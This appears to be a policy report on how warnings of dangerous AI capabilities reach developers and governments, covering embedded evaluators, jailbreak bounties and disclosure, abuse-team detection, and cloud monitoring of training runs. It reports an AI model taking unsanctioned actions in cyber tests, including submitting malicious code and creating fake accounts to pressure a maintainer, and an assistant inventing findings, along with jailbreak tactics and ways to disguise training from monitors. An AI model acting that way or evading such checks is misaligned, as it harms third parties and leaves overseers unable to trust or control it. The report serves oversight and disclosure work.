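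More access wouldn't solve every problem. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators need expertise in the particular system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. Evaluators who test only the model can underestimate an agent built from it, because the surrounding software (the "harness") may make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

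Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would address part of Gyges's complaint, but a legal right to stay on site would address more of it and make it much less risky for evaluators to write a harsh report.

### Government testers

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so when one of their testers sees a sign of dangerous capability, someone in government already knows. The tester doesn't have to negotiate over a press release or wonder whether a contract allows them to call an official, although the officials who could act may work in another department and need persuading. But the institutes' access depends on agreements that developers can end, so the institutes too have a reason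 to stay on good terms with the companies.

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests against people who weren't involved in them. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

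The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and had switched off the safeguards that customers encounter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI therefore saw behaviour that an ordinary user might never see, but it also exposed strangers to that behaviour. AISI published an incident report on 4 August and has since tightened its test environments and monitoring. A private company might have been slower to admit the same mistake, as OpenAI was with the Medicare site.

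AISI then tried to find out why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

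The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. A developer that can examine only its own models in depth would struggle to make that comparison. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to treat the situation as unreal. Otherwise a tester might dismiss a warning sign for that reason.

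Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. Mowshowitz recounts a criticism that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the earlier break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. In AISI's test the internet connection was intentional, so a misconfiguration can't explain why Mythos 5 invented fake people to pressure a real one.

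## What happens when an independent researcher or bounty hunter finds something?

Independent researchers and bounty hunters usually have to get past a model's safeguards before they can see what it can do, and most can't start until the developer releases it. AISI, by contrast, tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off.

Outsiders make up for some of this through their numbers. In an early Anthropic bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break a prototype of the company's safeguards. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, went to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break it, that would add up to 20,000 hours. Much of that effort would be clumsy and repetitive, but some of those people would know languages or trades that the company's testers don't.

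### What a jailbreak reveals

These people mostly report jailbreaks, some much more serious than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three degrees. The company's filters deliberately block many harmless requests so that they are more likely to catch harmful ones, and a minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer some of those harmless requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

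At the end of June 2026, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but researchers have found such jailbreaks in other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

A jailbreak can be the first public evidence of a capability. Fable 5 passes requests for exploits to an older model, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of how well the underlying model could hack. Someone who got past the filters might see that skill directly. But if other tools, such as a weaker model, can produce the same output without a jailbreak, the finding is evidence about the safeguards and shows nothing new about the model's abilities.

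Outsiders can also discover an ability that the developer's tests missed, by giving the model a task nobody at the company thought of or by building better software around the model. They may not need a jailbreak, since a developer is unlikely to have built a filter for an ability it doesn't know about.

### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted what he said was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic denied that his posts proved a real jailbreak. 0DIN, which has a commercial interest because it runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, said it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5.

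The finding that reached the government came from researchers at Amazon. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

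On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the formal order at 5:21 that afternoon. The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from the two models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, less than four days after Fable 5 went on sale.

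Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the jailbreak exposed no new capability.

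Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report seemed to justify. According to The Decoder, she did not consider the finding a jailbreak, because defenders ask models for this kind of help all the time.

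A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Both sides may have had a point, since officials had hours to judge a technical report and the company that understood it best also had the most to lose.

The order probably had other causes besides Amazon's report. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over military use of its models and upset officials by widening access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told them that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

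The standoff lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often.

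The warning moved very quickly, reaching a cabinet member two days after the model's release, and the government acted a day later. But officials acted before anyone had established what the finding meant. Amazon was also far from a typical finder. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was in the first group of companies to receive Mythos, and its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary on the day he asked.

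Barton-Cooper has worked on breaking models' safeguards for years. In October 2025 he emailed xAI, now part of SpaceX, about a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. His finding appeared much more alarming than Amazon's, but he received only an automated reply.

### What the developers offer

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in that model. The programme runs through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies, and anyone may submit a report. Anthropic's older programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks admits only invited researchers. The table compares both with OpenAI's programme for biological risks, using the companies' announcements and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the terms.

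| Programme | Who may enter | Top reward | What the finder may disclose | Who judges the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN jailbreaks | Invited researchers | $25,000 in 2025 | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Anthropic, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | Nothing | The finding, once the timing is agreed; may also tell other developers | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale |
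| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing without consent | OpenAI, by an unpublished standard |

The payments have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July, when it turned a temporary contest into a permanent programme. The contest, set out in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered its full reward only to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

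An exceptional security flaw in OpenAI's products can now earn a researcher more than three times as much as a universal biological jailbreak, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. In March 2026, OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as an attacker's text taking over a user's agent. It pays at most $7,500 and excludes jailbreaks, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

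Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, but these have no space to explain how a jailbreak works. Google argues that a bounty is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. The Fable 5 case suggests otherwise, at least for a narrow jailbreak, since Anthropic had a filter against the reported technique in under three weeks.

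None of these programmes is clearly designed for someone who discovers a dangerous ability without breaking any safeguard. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closest, because OpenAI will consider unlisted flaws case by case. But OpenAI expects a flaw to have discrete steps that would fix it, and there may be none if the problem is the ability itself.

### Why a finder might publish at once

A researcher who pursues a bounty may earn nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone expects to spend 200 hours on OpenAI's biological challenge and has a 5% chance of winning the $50,000 prize. Their expected pay is 0.05 × $50,000 ÷ 200, or $12.50 an hour. People with the right skills could earn far more elsewhere, so most participants must want something besides the money.

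Independent researchers want to build a reputation, among other things, and a confidentiality agreement prevents that. A post on X is free, takes a minute, and proves who found the jailbreak first. It may also get a faster response from the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers choose to publish there. They also cite a security researcher who had recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its promises to them. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

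Other finders keep quiet because they fear losing the account they need for their work or facing legal threats from the company. Trying to get dangerous answers out of a model breaks most developers' terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak is also admitting to a violation.

Developers have reasons to discourage reports. They like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them an incentive to grade a jailbreak as minor. A report also creates a record, so if someone later uses the same jailbreak to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can show that the company knew about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear of liability may explain some of developers' silence, but they have no direct evidence that it did in any particular case. An outsider couldn't tell whether the cause was fear of liability, overworked staff or a neglected inbox.

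### Safe harbours and coordinated disclosure

A safe harbour is meant to remove the fear of legal action for people who find flaws. In its security bounty policy dated May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules, but Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. It is unclear whether the promise extends to people who study jailbreaks, because the programme covers infrastructure and code and puts jailbreaks out of scope. The promise also doesn't mention keeping the researcher's account open. The policy does give an email address for reporting jailbreaks.

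The most developed alternative comes from ordinary computer security. Since 1988, CERT/CC, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of software flaws, worked with every affected company on a fix, and published the details afterwards. The finder agrees to keep the flaw private, usually for a few months, and the company accepts that it will then become public.

In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a similar system for AI flaws. They found that people reported AI harms ad hoc, and argued that AI flaws differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own process. For example, a programmer can often fix a software vulnerability completely by changing a few lines, whereas Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 stops nearly all uses of the technique and also blocks some innocent users.

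Parts of such a system now exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond. Some evaluators have also adopted their own disclosure rules. Transluce, under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, tells the developer about a universal jailbreak before telling the public, as it would with a security hole. It treats most other bad behaviour by models separately, to protect its freedom to publish.

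A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but there is not yet a single channel for reporting it to all of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report separately to each affected organisation. Someone whose jailbreak works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would have to send five reports, three of them to companies whose disclosure programmes don't accept jailbreaks. Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which has brokered an agreement for sharing such information, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

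Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant officials at once. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, so he knows the problem firsthand and might also benefit from the proposal.

### How much secrecy the danger justifies

Developers' best argument for secrecy is that details help attackers, which is plainly true of a jailbreak that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the company has fixed it. They cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

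The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July reflects the same view. It scores a cyber jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which the company may raise but not lower. For how easily an attacker could learn of it, a public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity level even though the model hasn't changed. Unfortunately, a jailbreak reported privately may also get a lower score, and so a slower response, than one posted on X.

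A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have counted as serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get level 0. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the finding in it should also be at or near level 0. Anthropic drafted the scale after the suspension and has an interest in that result, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also working on the scale. Even an imperfect scale might have helped officials ask a better question on 12 June, namely whether other models could do the same thing.

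Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about CBRN ones because of outside pressure, not because of the relative danger. The timing supports them, since the company opened the cyber programme just as it was repairing its relationship with the government. But the difference is also defensible. When a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, defenders can use the same information to fix it, whereas no comparable fix would protect the population if a model produced a workable recipe for a biological weapon.

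That reasoning justifies keeping the recipe secret, and probably the prompt that produced it, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can never mention that a jailbreak existed, even years after the company fixed it. A fixed jailbreak might still work on another company's model, which is a reason to tell that company, but the confidentiality terms don't clearly allow this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms.

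Their claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak is slightly too strong, because Anthropic does provide an email address. But iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators from CERT/CC's parent institute, described several ways past Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher alleges that the company doesn't reply to emailed reports and that a jailbreak still works. This is one side's account, but it closely resembles what Barton-Cooper says happened at xAI.

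Secrecy also limits what officials can learn. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The company decides which ones are significant, and a bounty hunter who disagrees with its decision about a biological jailbreak has signed away the right to tell officials.

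## When do the teams that police misuse of AI services tell anyone?

AI companies' abuse teams usually close the user's account and tell no one else. They report some serious cases to the police, victims or other companies, and publish a few, often months later. State laws require developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but for most misuse the company decides who else to tell.

### From a flag to a ban

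OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which also describes how it detects and reviews misuse. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (models trained to recognise a kind of content), blocklists, and tools that compare files with known harmful ones. Trained reviewers then assess each flagged conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A banned user can appeal.

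Some misuse looks harmless in any one conversation, so abuse teams also study accounts. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic looks for signs that someone is reselling access or working from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. It can require such users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't.

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Its threat reports cover far fewer operations, chosen because they are notable or new. These reports show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is.

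### What real use reveals

Abuse teams see what people ask AI models to do. A test can show that a model could help with a biological weapon, but not that anyone would use it that way.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic was worried enough to keep investigating after the block, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

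Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the researcher to two of its weakest, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. A test could have shown that those models were weak at biology, but not that a scientist who probably had access to the virus wanted their help anyway.

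Anthropic doesn't accuse these scientists of intending harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The same experiments could help people prepare for a natural outbreak, and an abuse team can see what someone is asking for much more easily than it can tell why.

Real-world use can also be evidence of a dangerous capability. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least four websites with a previously undocumented technique. Anthropic believes a campaign on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

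But such evidence arrives late, because abuse teams mostly learn what people do with models that are already on sale. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a case of copying, involved its strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

### What abuse teams miss

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its scientists were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists still reached Claude through partners with these agreements.

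Resellers hide individual users by mixing their requests together in one account. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Stolen keys hide attackers even better, because their traffic appears to come from the legitimate owner. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign.

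A large operation can also divide its requests among many accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, about as many as an ordinary light user.

Other operations divide their work among models from different companies. The developers of the chikungunya platform used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more and more of the groups OpenAI banned seemed to be using several companies' models.

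Abuse teams cannot see how people use models that they run from downloaded weights. One user, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese defence researcher, built software for planning attacks on air defences, with sample targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic learned of that model only because the same person was also using Claude. When someone runs a downloaded model on rented servers, the cloud host might notice the computing load but would rarely know its purpose.

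This blind spot grows as capabilities spread. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers. Its research suggests that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied answers contain little on those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. One of the accused developers is Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Hugging Face ran a GLM model on its own machines to investigate the July break-in, and an attacker could run the same model just as privately.

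### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) recounts that the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. This worked until Anthropic detected the sustained activity. At the campaign's peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, faster than any human hacker could.

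Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, alerting victims where it thought this appropriate, and working with the authorities. It counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It told the public in November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

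This was much faster than OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach, when it waited 29 days to tell the victim. But Anthropic detected the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It didn't say when the first one happened, so outsiders can't tell how long its abuse team had missed them.

The campaign is weaker evidence of a new capability than the headline figure suggests. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but that figure measures its share of the labour, not how many break-ins would have failed without it. Most of the hackers' tools were standard and freely available. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything it told them.

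Outsiders had little to check the account against, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to search for the same group. Its September 2026 report improves on this by listing traces for several operations. But nobody outside the company can read the conversations on which it bases its conclusions, and The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that its claims "cannot be verified".

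### What spies tell a chatbot

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises the Russian case in OpenAI's October 2026 report on influence campaigns. The operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of what the centre published.

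*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) says that reports tidied up with ChatGPT exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The case was valuable because of what the reports contained, since tidying up a report is hardly a dangerous capability. OpenAI passed information to the authorities.

Security firms see other parts of the same operations. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel WiFi systems to steal data from guests, and was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Microsoft had already published a report on this method in July, though that doesn't show which company noticed the group first. Anthropic could add the group's plans and target list because the hackers had used Claude to run much of the operation. The attack on Hugging Face involved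 no customer for an abuse team to watch, and the company detected it through its own monitoring.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025 for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

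The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for a referral. The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

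Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that, from what OpenAI could see in June, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a date, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria.

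OpenAI had begun revising the criteria "several months" before that letter, so the looser criteria may already have existed when the attack happened. If they did, applying them to accounts it had already banned for violence might have brought this one back to someone's attention. A company that changes its threshold should probably review its old decisions, at least the close ones.

Who made the decision is in dispute. Thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told Bond that public relations played no part and that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised in April for not alerting the police.

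In its letter, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and review the thresholds of its automated systems. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province has also asked the federal government for a law that would hold AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

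ChatGPT allegedly advised the attacker on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*), but the company's reviewers were worried about her intentions, not about what the model could do.

The case still matters for early warning because the system detected the sign and several employees recognised it, but the people with the power to pass the warning on did not do so. The wording of the threshold matters too. A rule that requires harm to be imminent suits a case like a person with a gun, but a sign of dangerous capability rarely comes with an identifiable victim or date. Anthropic voluntarily told the authorities about the chikungunya application, even though it had neither.

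### Why not report everyone?

Kwon says that ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so even a very accurate system would produce a great many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a billion users are planning serious violence. Software flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 other users. Human reviewers then decide which flagged users to report. A strict reviewer reports 90% of the real cases among them and 1% of the false alarms, while a lenient reviewer reports 95% and 5%.

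| Who the company reports | Real planners reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 900 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Those a lenient reviewer keeps | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |
| Those a strict reviewer keeps | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

Moving from strict to lenient review catches 45 more planners and sends the police to 4,000 more people who were planning nothing. Many people would accept that trade if each planner would otherwise kill several people. The trade looks worse if the police can't do much with a vague warning, or if they get so many warnings that they stop reading them.

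OpenAI has similarly argued that too many referrals to police could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm that represents victims. Referrals may also lead users to stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have steered them towards help, or to switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. A company with customers worldwide also has to decide which police forces it would trust with their conversations.

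Privacy is a concern even before a company refers a case to anyone, because someone has to read the chats. In 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who intended to harm others. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked in response whether the company scanned all conversations, including those of paying customers. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to spot misuse. Both concerns are reasonable, and a rule could let customers keep ordinary work private while still requiring companies to retain data from the riskiest biological or cyber services.

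American law largely leaves the decision to report to the company. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops the providers it covers from volunteering the content of people's communications to the government. A provider may do so, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception fits an imminent shooting much better than a worrying research programme. It is also unsettled how far the Act covers chatbot conversations. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the Tumbler Ridge case showed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

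The published figures don't show how often OpenAI goes to the police on its own initiative. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests from authorities and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026, but no count of voluntary referrals for violence. It also lists 126,597 child-safety reports in those six months, about 700 a day. Those go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews reports and forwards them to the police. An abuse team that finds signs of a dangerous capability has to work out whom to call, because such signs lack the fairly clear definition and known destination that reports of child abuse material have.

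### Telling other companies

A company can often warn another developer without sharing users' private conversations. Network addresses, payment patterns and descriptions of a technique may be enough for the other developer to search its own records.

In one case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people, deceiving at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role play. Another company's model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model generated images. No single developer could see the whole operation, but Anthropic saw enough to recognise the fraud. It shared what it knew with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded review. It also alerted the developers whose models the chikungunya platform had used.

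Developers can also share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but most of the exchanges that Anthropic describes seem to have been direct. These exchanges depend on goodwill between competitors, because a company that shares a warning reveals that someone misused its product and may help a rival fix a weakness that customers would otherwise have noticed. But companies also have a reason to share, since banning a user achieves little if they can move to another service.

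Anthropic watched the Chinese company Zhipu try to copy Fable's hacking skills and give up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. The other developer may have seen only a new customer interested in security puzzles.

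## What can cloud providers and insurers learn about AI developers?

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers and buy liability insurance, so both kinds of business learn things about a developer that the public doesn't. A cloud provider knows how much computing a developer does but very little about the resulting models. An insurer can ask about the models directly, but many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, which leaves them little reason to ask.

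### What a cloud provider sees

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) identifies what cloud providers already record, based on their privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Names, billing address, bank details, network addresses | Yes, though a customer can fake much of it |
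| Rented hardware | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing, and a customer can hardly fake it |
| Activity of the whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Activity of single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No, by design |

Cloud providers open a customer's files only with the customer's permission, to keep their machines running, or when the law compels them. Most of the evidence of danger so far has been in such files. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other and the transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins would count as customer data if they were on a rented server. So would the Hugging Face credentials that the agents stored with an outside host in July 2026.

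A provider might occasionally detect an escape just by monitoring network traffic. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet, so a sudden stream of outgoing connections would look odd. But developers also run agents that are supposed to browse the web, and from the outside, their normal browsing looks much like an attack on a website.

### Telling a training run from other work

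In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at full power, then draw less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips running a model that answers users' questions draw power much more irregularly.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The software distinguished training from everything else with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. An inspector is unlikely to be able to put a probe on every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined what a power meter on the whole building could reveal.

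In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% rate of false alarms. At that rate, continuous monitoring would produce about three false alarms a day, but combining a full day's readings lowers the rate to 0.1% per run. Operators can disguise the rhythm to some extent, but the method still detected at least 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. In small-scale experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

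Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they concede that other work with a similar cycle would set off the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation and financial modelling as heavy computing that power data alone can't distinguish from AI training. Cloud providers can add network traffic and chip activity to the power data. Older classifiers using such data reached 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues think that may still be too low. If ten of a provider's 1,000 largest jobs were training runs that it had to report, a 5% error rate would lead it to wrongly report about 50 other jobs.

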